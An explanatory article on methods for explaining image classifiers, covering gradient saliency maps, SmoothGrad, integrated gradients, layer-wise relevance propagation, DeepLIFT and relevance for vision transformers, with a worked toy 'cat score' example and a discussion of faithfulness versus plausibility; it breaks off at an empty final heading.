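# Explaining image classifiers: saliency maps, attribution methods and the text generated from them

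## What an explanation of an image classifier has to supply

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on labelled pictures. ImageNet, a collection that much of the research uses, has about 1.3 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. A trained network can label a new picture quite accurately, but the label comes without reasons, and reading the weights explains little because there are millions of them.

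Explanation methods try to recover some of the reasons for a classifier's result afterwards. Most are post-hoc, meaning they work on an already trained classifier without changing its design or training. According to *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of the field, they use either signals inside the network or its response to perturbations (deliberate changes to the image). Their best-known product is the saliency map. To make one, the method gives each part of the image a number for its contribution to the result, called an attribution, and overlays these numbers on the image as a heatmap.

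### From pixels to class scores

A colour image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. In a convolutional network, the older of the two main designs, the first layer slides a set of small filters over this grid. At each position the network multiplies the filter's weights by the pixel values underneath, adds up the products and usually replaces a negative sum with zero. The results for one filter, or channel, form a grid called a feature map, with large values where the image resembled the filter's pattern. The next layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of feature maps, and so on. Early channels tend to respond to edges and colours, while deeper ones may respond to fur or eyes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduced a way to display the input patterns that activate a feature map at any layer.

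The last layer combines what the earlier layers have computed into one number per class, the class score $S_c$ (also called a logit). A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Explaining a class's score is different from explaining its probability. Suppose a network has only two classes, cat and dog, and both score 2, so each has a probability of 0.5. If covering part of the picture lowers the dog score to 0 but leaves the cat score at 2, the cat probability rises to 0.88, although the evidence for "cat" has not changed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) therefore uses scores to generate pictures typical of a class, because a procedure that maximises the probability can succeed by lowering the other classes' scores. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and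 colleagues, 2025) instead uses probabilities to test saliency maps, because they have fixed bounds and better reflect the model's output.

The other main design is the vision transformer. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues built it by applying a language-processing architecture to images with as few changes as possible (*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, 2020). It cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into squares of $P \times P$ pixels, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ squares. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) gives the usual ImageNet sizes as 224 × 224 pixels for the image and 16 × 16 for each square, which makes 196 squares of 768 numbers each. The network multiplies each square's numbers by a trained matrix and adds a vector that encodes the square's position. The resulting vector, called a patch token, represents the square from then on. An additional token, the class token, corresponds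 to no square. In every layer, a step called self-attention lets each token take in information from all the others, and the network computes the class scores from the final state of the class token alone.

Self-attention is global, so a patch token deep in the network still corresponds to one square of the image but may hold information from anywhere in it. This makes it harder to draw a map from the tokens. Deep feature maps have a milder version of the problem, since each cell depends on a sizeable region of the image. The two kinds of grid are similar enough that Dosovitskiy and colleagues could test hybrid models that use the cells of a convolutional network's feature maps as tokens.

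One more piece of machinery comes up constantly, the gradient. Brighten one pixel very slightly, and the cat score moves slightly too. The ratio of the two changes is the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel, and the gradient is the list of these ratios for every input number, 150,528 of them for a 224 × 224 colour image. A single backward pass through the network (back-propagation) computes them all. Training uses the same procedure, except that it takes derivatives with respect to the weights and then adjusts them, whereas here the weights stay fixed. Simonyan and colleagues motivate the gradient by way of a linear classifier, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, where the size of each weight directly gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but near one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

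$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A gradient describes only how tiny changes to this picture affect the classifier's output. The effect of a larger change, such as deleting a whole ear, can be quite different.

### Four questions

Someone who asks why a network labelled a photograph "Northern Flicker" (a North American woodpecker) could be asking for several different things.

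They may want to know where in the picture the evidence lay, which a saliency map shows. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) includes one for this bird, and it highlights the head, in particular the black eye and a red stripe.

The map does not show whether the stripe's colour, its shape, or both mattered. Achtibat and colleagues also report that such maps almost always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species, which makes them poor guides to why the label was this species and not another. Explaining what the evidence was requires a concept, a property people can name, tied to some pattern inside the network. With their own method, Achtibat and colleagues trace the score back through one channel at a time and show example image patches for which that channel mattered most.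 They label the channels for the flicker "red spot", "black eyes", "dots" and so on, and say that these names are their subjective reading of the examples.

Third, an explanation has to show how much each piece of evidence counted. The colours of a heatmap rank the pixels, but they don't give totals for concepts such as "dots" and "red spot". Adding up the attributions that belong to each concept gives those totals. For the flicker, the dotted texture was the most relevant feature, even though the heatmap is brightest at the head. The dots are presumably less prominent on the map because they are spread thinly over the bird's body.

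Finally, the person may want to know what change to the image would have produced a different label. A counterfactual explanation shows this with an altered image. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, take a second image that the classifier assigns to another class and look for a region of it that, when pasted over a region of the first, pushes the classifier towards that class. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, also require the altered image to look realistic and stay close to the original. A saliency map can't show what change would alter the label, because even if a region is strong evidence for the label, the rest of the image may be enough to produce the same label without it.

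Each of these questions also implies a comparison. Elisha and colleagues distinguish between "Why husky?", "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and "Why dog?". A map that highlights fur texture might answer the shih-tzu question well but be irrelevant to why the picture counts as a dog and not a cat. They complain that the field has not agreed on what saliency maps are for, and that most tests cover only the plain "Why husky?" form.

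Some newer methods are designed to answer more than one question with a single output. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) produces maps intended to show where each concept appears and how it contributes to the prediction. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) lists natural-language justifications as a family of explanation techniques beside attribution, concepts and counterfactuals, but text is a way to present an answer to any of the four questions, provided that the answer has already been worked out.

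### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be convincing but wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The paper is about language systems, but both terms apply unchanged to images.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) provides the best illustration. It compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, the other an older kind of model that classifies by statistics of local image features (Fisher vectors). Both did well on horses. For some horse pictures, though, the deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector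 model's heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, where a small tag named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. When the researchers cut the tag out, the Fisher vector model's horse score fell considerably, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model switched from "car" to "horse".

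Most people would accept the explanation "this is a horse because of the animal's body and the rider on its back". It is roughly faithful to the deep network but false for the Fisher vector model, which gives the same label to the same tagged photograph. For the Fisher vector model, "because of the lettering in the corner" is much closer to the truth, though it sounds absurd. A reader cannot tell from the wording whether either explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who could tell whether it matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An experiment on the Fisher vector model exposed its reliance on the lettering.

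They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it must leave something out, and a determined search will always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

### One decision or the whole model

The heatmap of a tagged horse explains one decision, but people easily mistake it for a description of the classifier. The mistake would be harmless for a linear model, which gives each feature the same weight in every picture. In a deep network, the important features vary from picture to picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the wheelhouse was decisive for some ships, and the sails or the bow for others.

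Describing a model as a whole takes a different kind of output from explaining a single prediction. Simonyan and colleagues produced both kinds in the same paper. They generated an artificial image that gives a class a high score, which shows what the network has learned about that class in general, and they computed a map for one class in one photograph. Researchers can also describe a model by collecting many explanations of single predictions. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the Fisher vector model's heatmaps for the horse pictures by similarity and found four strategies. The model relied on a horse and rider, on hurdles and other riding scenery, on a tag in upright pictures, or on a tag in wide ones. A single map would have revealed only one. The same analysis showed that the deep network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly from the padding added at the borders to make the pictures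 square, which the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

The term "saliency map" has an older meaning, which causes some confusion. In the study of human vision, and in applications such as video compression, a saliency map marks the parts of a picture that draw people's eyes first, and researchers test it against eye-tracking recordings. A classifier's saliency map belongs to a particular picture, network and class, and can change when any of them does. It has nothing to do with gaze, and describing it as where the network "looks" is misleading because the network processes every pixel.

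### From the classifier to the reader

Producing an explanation in words takes several steps. The classifier computes its scores, and an attribution method or a related method extracts evidence about them. A program then writes the evidence into an evidence record, a structured file with labelled fields, often in JSON. An explanation generator, now usually a language model, turns the record into text that a person reads and uses.

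*Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek, 2024) describes a system that generates text explanations for a small convolutional network. The system picks the ten channels with the most influence on the predicted class. A separate captioning program gives each channel a short description based on the training images that activate it most. The system also divides each channel's feature map into a 3 × 3 grid and records the cells where activation exceeds half its maximum. GPT-4 then writes the explanation from a JSON record of this information. For one photograph, it wrote that the network had predicted "lakeside" because of water in the lower half, mountains in the upper half and walkways at the bottom.

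The record covers only two of the four questions, "what" and "where". It doesn't include how much each channel contributed to the label or what would change the label, so a text generator would have no basis for writing "mainly because of the water".

Each step can make the explanation less faithful, and the text cannot restore what an earlier step lost. Wojciechowski and colleagues identify two weak points, the selection of channels and the captions. Their instructions to GPT-4 look like a third. They tell the model to leave out detected patterns that do not fit the class, such as "animal heads" for the class "dentist", and never to mention the omission. This surely makes the text read better, but it would also remove the lettering from an explanation of the tagged horse.

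It is even riskier to skip the record and train a generator directly on explanations that people have written. Its output will sound like theirs, but Jacovi and Goldberg use this design as their example of plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness.

### A small example

With a real network nobody has the correct explanation to compare against, so it helps to have a toy classifier simple enough to read. Let three inputs record whether a picture contains a left ear, a right ear and whiskers, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, and let

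$$\text{cat score} = \min(1,\ \text{left ear} + \text{right ear}) + 0.5 \times \text{whiskers}$$

In the picture to be explained, all three inputs are 1, so the score is $\min(1, 2) + 0.5 = 1.5$. An explanation also needs a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of evidence. Here the baseline sets all three inputs to 0 and the score is 0, so the explanation has to account for the 1.5-point difference.

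The ears make the example awkward because either one alone brings the first term to its maximum of 1, and the second adds nothing. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a two-input network with the same behaviour, which it calls saturation, as a hard case for explanation methods. Real pictures contain a lot of this redundancy. Although the formula is fully visible, it does not determine how to divide one point between two ears when either alone would have produced it.

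## Tracing a class score back to the pixels

One family of methods divides the class score among the pixels by working backwards through the network. These methods all build on back-propagation, the procedure that computes gradients, and differ mainly in how they modify it. The oldest leaves it unmodified and shows the gradient as a picture.

### The gradient map

Simonyan and colleagues run the photograph through the network, choose a class (normally the one with the highest score) and back-propagate from its score to the image. This gives three derivatives for each colour pixel. The method ignores their signs, keeps the largest and places it at the pixel's position:

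$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the pixel's row and column, and $k$ is its colour channel.

A bright spot marks a pixel where a very small change would move the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and they tested this in the 2013 ImageNet localisation competition, where entrants had to draw boxes around objects. They took the brightest 5% of the map as a sample of the object's colours and the dimmest 30% as a sample of the background's. Because the map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, a segmentation algorithm then extended the object region to pixels of similar colour. With five guesses per picture, the method failed on 46.4% of the test pictures. The winner failed on 29.9%, but Simonyan and colleagues' network had been trained on labels alone, without boxes. The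 result shows that the gradient carries information about where the object is, but the competition did not test whether the bright pixels produced the score.

Up close, most gradient maps look like scattered bright dots that follow the object only roughly. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspect that meaningless local variation in the gradient causes much of this. They gradually added a fixed pattern of random noise to one photograph, keeping it too faint for a person to notice. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel's red, green and blue values fluctuated by amounts that were large even compared with the biggest derivative in the image.

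This is unsurprising given how the networks are built. A ReLU is an operation that replaces a negative sum with zero, and a network built from ReLUs and weighted sums is piecewise linear. The gradient is constant within a tiny region of possible images and jumps at the region's border. Nothing in ordinary training pushes neighbouring regions to have similar gradients. Smilkov and colleagues admit that the scattered pixels may really be central to the decision, in which case the map is an accurate picture of an odd process. Their experiment makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

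A map's appearance also depends partly on how people draw it. A few pixels usually have gradients far above the rest, and unless the software caps them (Smilkov and colleagues use the 99th percentile), the map may come out almost entirely black. People also choose whether to keep the gradient's sign. A dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients, since brightening the ball would weaken the evidence, while a white ball on a dark background has positive ones. Dropping the sign gave clearer pictures on ImageNet for this reason, but the map then no longer shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

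### Multiplying, masking and averaging

The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, but people who ask why a picture got its label usually want to know how much each pixel contributed to the score. In a linear model with score $\sum_i w_i x_i$, the contribution of input $i$ is $w_i x_i$. **Gradient × input** applies the same idea to a deep network by multiplying each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product as a linear estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. In their example pictures, the maps look much better than plain gradients.

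Part of that improvement may be an illusion. As Smilkov and colleagues point out, a sharp black-and-white edge in the photograph produces an edge in the product even if the gradient has none there. The multiplication also hides every pixel whose value is zero. If zero means black, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. (Zero does not always mean black. Simonyan and colleagues' network, for example, took pictures from which the average training picture had been subtracted, so there the invisible colour would be a middling one.)

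**Guided backpropagation** changes the backward pass itself. Springenberg and colleagues introduced it in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) to show which parts of an image excite a particular unit deep in the network. The ordinary gradient stops at a ReLU if the ReLU's input was negative when the image went through. Zeiler and Fergus's earlier display method instead stops the backward signal wherever the signal itself is negative. Guided backpropagation stops it in either case:

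$$R_{\text{below}} = R_{\text{above}} \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{ReLU input} > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R_{\text{above}} > 0]$$

$R_{\text{above}}$ is the signal from the layer above, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The rule removes influences that would lower the unit's activity, and it produces very sharp pictures.

These maps are much weaker as explanations of a class score. Evidence against the class can disappear, and the maps for different classes tend to resemble each other. Smilkov and colleagues compared maps for two objects in the same photograph and found that, of the methods they tried, guided backpropagation was the worst at separating the two classes. It also tended to fail on pictures with a uniform background. Replacing a network's trained weights with random ones tests this weakness more directly.

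**SmoothGrad**, Smilkov and colleagues' own proposal, leaves the backward pass alone and averages over many of them. It makes $n$ copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each and averages the resulting gradient maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{1}^{n} M_c\left(x + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)\right)$$

$M_c$ is the gradient map for class $c$, and $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging the maps cancels out jumps that differ from copy to copy and keeps what the copies have in common. The maps looked best with noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. The averaging can also be combined with other gradient-based methods.

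Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than plain gradients. They call a map coherent when its highlights fall on the object and not on the background. This criterion tests plausibility, so the heatmap that revealed the lettering in the corner of the horse photographs would have scored badly, even though it correctly showed what the classifier relied on.

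SmoothGrad also introduces some noise of its own. A pure white pixel already has the highest possible value, so half of the random additions push it outside the range of real photographs. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining noise to such out-of-range samples, puts their share at up to 12.62%, and adapts the sampling to reduce it. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) offers a theory of why adding noise makes the saliency map less noisy. It also covers two related methods, NoiseGrad and FusionGrad (a mixture of NoiseGrad and SmoothGrad).

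### Where the gradient is zero

None of these repairs helps with the cat from the earlier example. Its score was $\min(1,\ \text{left ear} + \text{right ear}) + 0.5 \times \text{whiskers}$, and all three inputs were 1. The ears add up to 2, well past the point where the first term stops growing. If the left ear became slightly fainter, they would add up to 1.99, and the term would still be 1. So the derivative is 0 for each ear and 0.5 for the whiskers, and the gradient is

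$$(0,\ 0,\ 0.5)$$

Because of saturation, the ears don't appear on the map, even though they contribute 1 point of the cat's score of 1.5. Gradient × input gives the same three numbers as the plain gradient, since every input is 1. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, gives nearly the same result. With 20% noise, the two ear inputs would sum to less than 1 in only about one of every 5,000 copies, so an average over 50 copies would nearly always leave both ears at zero.

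Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define a formal requirement called sensitivity that rules out this failure. If an image and its baseline differ in one feature but produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. Gradients violate this requirement when the output rises and then levels off.

It is less clear how often saturation matters in practice. On a network for handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found that a method designed to handle saturation did about as well as gradient × input, and they concluded that saturation was probably uncommon there. It may be more common in photographs with many redundant cues. A gradient map alone cannot show whether a dark region was irrelevant or saturated.

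### Integrated gradients

The ears do affect the cat score, but only closer to the baseline, where less of them is present. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore propose integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradients along the whole path from the baseline to the image.

Suppose the baseline $x'$ is a black picture and the image is $x$. Brighten the black picture in many small steps until it becomes the image. In one small step, the change in the class score is very nearly the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's derivative times that pixel's change. Adding up the steps gives the total change in the score. Every term in that double sum belongs to one pixel, so the terms can be grouped by pixel, and each pixel's total is its attribution. With infinitely many steps the sum becomes an integral:

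$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial S_c\left(x' + \alpha (x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In words, take a pixel's average derivative along the way and multiply it by how far the pixel moved. Because the method only regroups the terms of the total change, the attributions add up to that change:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = S_c(x) - S_c(x')$$

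Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

For the cat, the baseline is (0, 0, 0), and at point $\alpha$ of the path all three inputs equal $\alpha$. The ears then add up to $2\alpha$. Up to the halfway point the first term is still growing and each ear has a derivative of 1. Beyond it the derivative is 0. The average is 0.5, and each ear moved by 1, so each ear receives 0.5. The whiskers have a derivative of 0.5 throughout. The result is

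$$(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5)$$

and it adds up to 1.5, the full change in the score.

A computer has to use a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking the sum and adding steps if it is off. With 20 steps on the cat, one step lands on the kink at the halfway point, where the derivative is ambiguous. If the software takes it to be zero, each ear gets 0.45 and the total is 1.4 instead of 1.5, an error of almost 7% that the check would catch. The check only tests the total, which can be correct even when it is badly divided among the pixels.

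The division depends on the path. If we start again from nothing but bring in the whole left ear before any of the right one, the left ear gets the entire point and the right ear gets nothing. The result is $(1, 0, 0.5)$, which also adds up to 1.5. Sundararajan and colleagues choose the straight line because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. They add that averaging over many paths would also meet this requirement, as Shapley values do by averaging over every order of bringing in the inputs. They also call preferring one answer to the other "somewhat subjective".

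"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" argues from axioms because its authors distrusted every experimental test they could think of. If deleting the highlighted pixels lowers the score, the explanation may be right, or the network may just be reacting to an unnatural picture. That worry is fair, but the axioms don't establish whether the half-darkened photographs used by the paper's method are a sensible source of evidence. Although these are presumably closer to real pictures than most artificial mixtures, a network might well respond to them in ways that have little to do with the original.

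The attributions can explain either a probability, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' formula, or the class score, as in the version above. Shrikumar and colleagues argue for scores because attributions to a probability can shrink as the evidence gets stronger. If the output rises from 0.5 at the baseline to almost 1 when the evidence is strong, one input with a value of 50 gets an attribution of 0.5, but two inputs with values of 100 each get only 0.25 apiece, because they split the same total. Attributions to the score grow with the evidence. Because softmax ignores anything that raises all the scores equally, Shrikumar and colleagues also suggest subtracting the average of a pixel's contributions to all classes from its contribution to this one. The remainder shows what favoured this class over the others.

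### What to use as the baseline

Completeness makes every attribution a comparison with the baseline, so attributions depend on which baseline is chosen. Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline image that scores near zero and contains no signal. A low score alone is not enough, because a picture of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed disturbance can also have an elephant score of zero, and attributions measured from it would partly reflect the microscope and the disturbance. The researchers normally use a black image. Random noise would also qualify, but black gives cleaner maps around edges.

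A drawback of the black baseline is that black pixels receive no attribution, however much the network depends on them. The formula multiplies a pixel's average derivative by $x_i - x'_i$, which is zero when the pixel is black in both the photograph and the baseline. For a black cat against a white wall, all of the attribution therefore falls on whatever is not black, which is mostly wall. A white baseline would allow attribution to the cat but give none to the white wall. Neither map contains an arithmetic mistake. With a black baseline, the attributions measure how the brightness of the pixels affected the class score, so they leave out any effect of the cat's pixels being dark.

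Something similar can happen to the toy cat without any colours. Suppose the baseline already contains the left ear, so it is (1, 0, 0) and has a score of 1. The left ear doesn't change along the path, so it gets zero attribution. The right ear does change, but the first term is already at its maximum, so the right ear gets zero too. The attributions are $(0, 0, 0.5)$, which correctly add up to the 0.5 difference between the scores.

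Shrikumar and colleagues advise asking what one wants to measure differences against and, in some cases, computing attributions for several baselines. In their work on DNA, they shuffle each sequence repeatedly and average over the shuffled versions. Averaging over black, white and noisy images would be a comparable precaution for photographs. This would at least prevent a single colour from being invisible, but it would make the result harder to put into words because the comparison would no longer be with one picture.

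### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation takes a different approach to the division. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the score itself, call it the relevance of the output unit, and pass it down one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels. The total has to stay the same in every layer:

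$$S_c = \dots = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}$$

$R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $l$, and layer 1 holds the pixels. This is the conservation rule.

The basic rule divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed when the image went through the network. Unit $i$ in the layer below contributes its activation times the connection weight, $z_{ik} = a_i w_{ik}$, to unit $k$. If unit $k$ has a relevance of 8 and two inputs that contributed 3 and 1, the first input gets $8 \times 3/4 = 6$ and the second gets $8 \times 1/4 = 2$. A unit that feeds several units above adds up the relevance it gets from each of them.

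Negative contributions are trickier. Inputs of 3 and −1 add up to 2, and the same relevance of 8 splits into 12 and −4. The minus sign is useful, since it marks an input that worked against the unit. But inputs of 3 and −2.9 add up to just 0.1, and the shares become 240 and −232. They still add up to 8, but two numbers of that size would swamp the rest of the map. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the size of the sum:

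$$R_i^{(l)} = \sum_k \frac{z_{ik}}{\sum_h z_{hk} + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\sum_h z_{hk}\right)} R_k^{(l+1)}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the oversized shares shrink to about 21.8 and −21.1, but some relevance is lost. The first pair, 3 and 1, now receives 4.8 and 1.6, a total of 6.4 instead of 8. Conservation therefore holds only approximately unless $\varepsilon$ is tiny. Practitioners often combine rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of networks that classify tissue samples, applies the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 1$ to the final layer and a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately to the convolutional layers.

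Conservation alone guarantees very little, as Bach and colleagues show with a deliberately poor rule that splits the relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. Under this rule, a score of 2 made from contributions of 3 and −1 is divided into 1.5 and 0.5. These still add up to 2, but evidence against the class is counted as evidence for it.

The method may not solve the problem of the missing ears. Sundararajan and colleagues group it with methods that get past flat regions by taking large steps instead of tiny ones. But Shrikumar and colleagues had shown the year before that, in a network built from ReLUs, the basic rule reduces to gradient × input if $\varepsilon$ is close to zero and the constants in each layer (the biases) receive their share of the relevance. Under those conditions, the ears should be missing again.

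The cat score can settle this if it is written as a network. There are at least two ways to build its first term. Writing $e$ for the sum of the two ears,

$$\min(1, e) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - e) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min(1, e) = e - \text{ReLU}(e - 1)$$

The two versions give the same score for every input. If the constants receive a share, relevance propagation gives $(0, 0, 0.5)$ for both, as the gradient does, and the missing point goes to the constants.

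When only the real inputs share the relevance, the two versions give different results. In the version on the left, the ReLU's output is zero for this cat, so it has no relevance to pass to the ears, and the whiskers receive everything, $(0, 0, 1.5)$. In the version on the right, each ear starts with a relevance of 1 and the ReLU has −1. The ReLU passes −0.5 back to each ear, which leaves $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. Both results conserve the score exactly.

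Sundararajan and colleagues regard such differences as a defect. They require implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every input should get the same attributions. Otherwise an accident of training could change the explanation without changing the classifier's behaviour. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad among the methods that meet this requirement and relevance propagation among those that fail it.

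The requirement is disputable. If a faithful explanation reflects how the model reached its output, different explanations might be justified for two networks that reach it differently. But this argument doesn't justify $(0, 0, 1.5)$. In the version on the left, the ReLU is at zero because the ears are there, and the rule gives them no credit for it. Guided backpropagation is at least as inconsistent here. It returns $(0, 0, 0.5)$ for the left version and $(1, 1, 0.5)$ for the right one, where it discards the negative signal that would have cancelled the ears.

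### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to handle saturation, and it gives credit for a ReLU that has been switched off. It runs the network on the image and on a baseline, which they call the reference, then passes the differences in each unit's activation back through the network. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which documents a software package for several of these methods, explains that relevance propagation computes relevances at every layer, while DeepLIFT computes multipliers and turns them into contributions at the end.

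A multiplier is a unit's contribution divided by how far the unit moved, so it resembles a derivative taken over a large step. For a ReLU or any other operation with a single input, the basic rule (Rescale) is

$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}$$

where $\Delta x$ is the change in the operation's input and $\Delta y$ the change in its output. Multipliers combine from layer to layer like derivatives, so one backward pass is enough, and the contributions add up to the difference between the two scores.

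In the left version of the cat network, the ReLU's input falls from 1 for the baseline to −1 for the cat, and its output falls from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT divides the output change of −1 by the input change of −2 to get a multiplier of 0.5, whereas the gradient would be 0. Each ear gets 0.5, and so do the whiskers. The right version gives the same numbers, but this is partly luck. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two equivalent networks for which DeepLIFT's attributions differ, because large steps do not always combine across layers as derivatives do.

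Using differences also removes a jump that occurs with gradient × input. For example, a unit might output zero until its input passes 10. Just below 10, gradient × input assigns the input a contribution of zero. Just above 10, it assigns slightly more than 10 to the input and −10 to the constant term, although the unit's output is barely above zero. DeepLIFT's contribution rises smoothly from zero.

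The Rescale rule can also mislead when a score depends on several pieces of evidence together. If a classifier's score is the smaller of two ear strengths, and a picture has 0.9 for the left ear and 0.6 for the right, Rescale gives all 0.6 of the score to the right ear. Integrated gradients do the same, because only the weaker ear limits the score near the straight path. A second rule, RevealCancel, considers positive and negative influences on a unit separately, averages the effect of each with and without the other, and gives 0.3 to each ear. However, it can also give credit to weak influences that a unit was correctly suppressing as noise. On DNA data, Shrikumar and colleagues got cleaner results by using RevealCancel only in the later part of the network.

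"Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences" includes one of the more concrete comparisons of attribution methods, a test on handwritten digits. For 1,000 pictures of a digit such as 8, the researchers ranked the pixels by their attribution for "8" minus their attribution for another digit, such as 6. They then erased up to 157 of the top pixels, a fifth of the picture, and measured how far the network moved from the original class towards the new one. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel moved it furthest, and guided backpropagation did poorly. Erasing a pixel presumably turns it into black background, which was also DeepLIFT's baseline, so the test makes the same change whose effect DeepLIFT measures. The result is weaker evidence about photographs, which have no background colour that means "nothing there".

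### Relevance in transformers

The sharing rule assumes a weighted sum with fixed weights, but vision transformers also contain other kinds of operations. Self-attention computes how strongly each token should draw on every other token, then multiplies these strengths by the information the tokens carry. Both factors depend on the image. If a strength of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 to give 2, there is no sum to divide in proportion. Normalisation steps, which rescale each token by its own spread, cause a similar problem.

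According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions applied relevance rules only within the attention blocks and did not redistribute relevance through the small conventional networks between them. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) extends the rules to the whole transformer. When two computed quantities are multiplied, it gives each half of the relevance. Shrikumar and colleagues had already proposed a rule for products that has the same effect when both factors are zero in the baseline. AttnLRP passes relevance unchanged through ordinary nonlinear steps with one input and one output.

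In practice nobody has to program the shares one by one. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which applies the method to forecasting models, describes the efficient form. The software runs a normal backward pass but substitutes modified derivatives at the nonlinear, attention and normalisation steps, and finally multiplies the result by the input:

$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x S_c$$

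The symbol $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication, and the tilde marks the modified gradient. AttnLRP therefore takes about as much compute as gradient × input. It has the same form, so it also assigns zero attribution to inputs that are zero.

*Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that LRP for transformers has lacked positional attribution. A method that counts only a patch's content loses the relevance that flows into the patch token's position vector. For images, this could matter when a class depends on where something is, such as sky at the top.

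*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which aims to reduce the work of writing rules. It runs on the record of elementary operations that deep-learning software already keeps for computing gradients, so it needs rules for those operations rather than a new implementation for each network design. When an operation cannot yet distribute its relevance because a value is missing, the program records a "promise" and resolves it later in the pass.

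*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares relevance with the effect of removing one input at a time. When the two disagree, leave-one-out may be the one that is wrong. Removing either ear from the cat leaves the score at 1.5, so leave-one-out gives the ears zero, the same result that saturation produced. An attribution method that gave them nonzero relevance would be better in this case.

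### Cost, access and the resulting text

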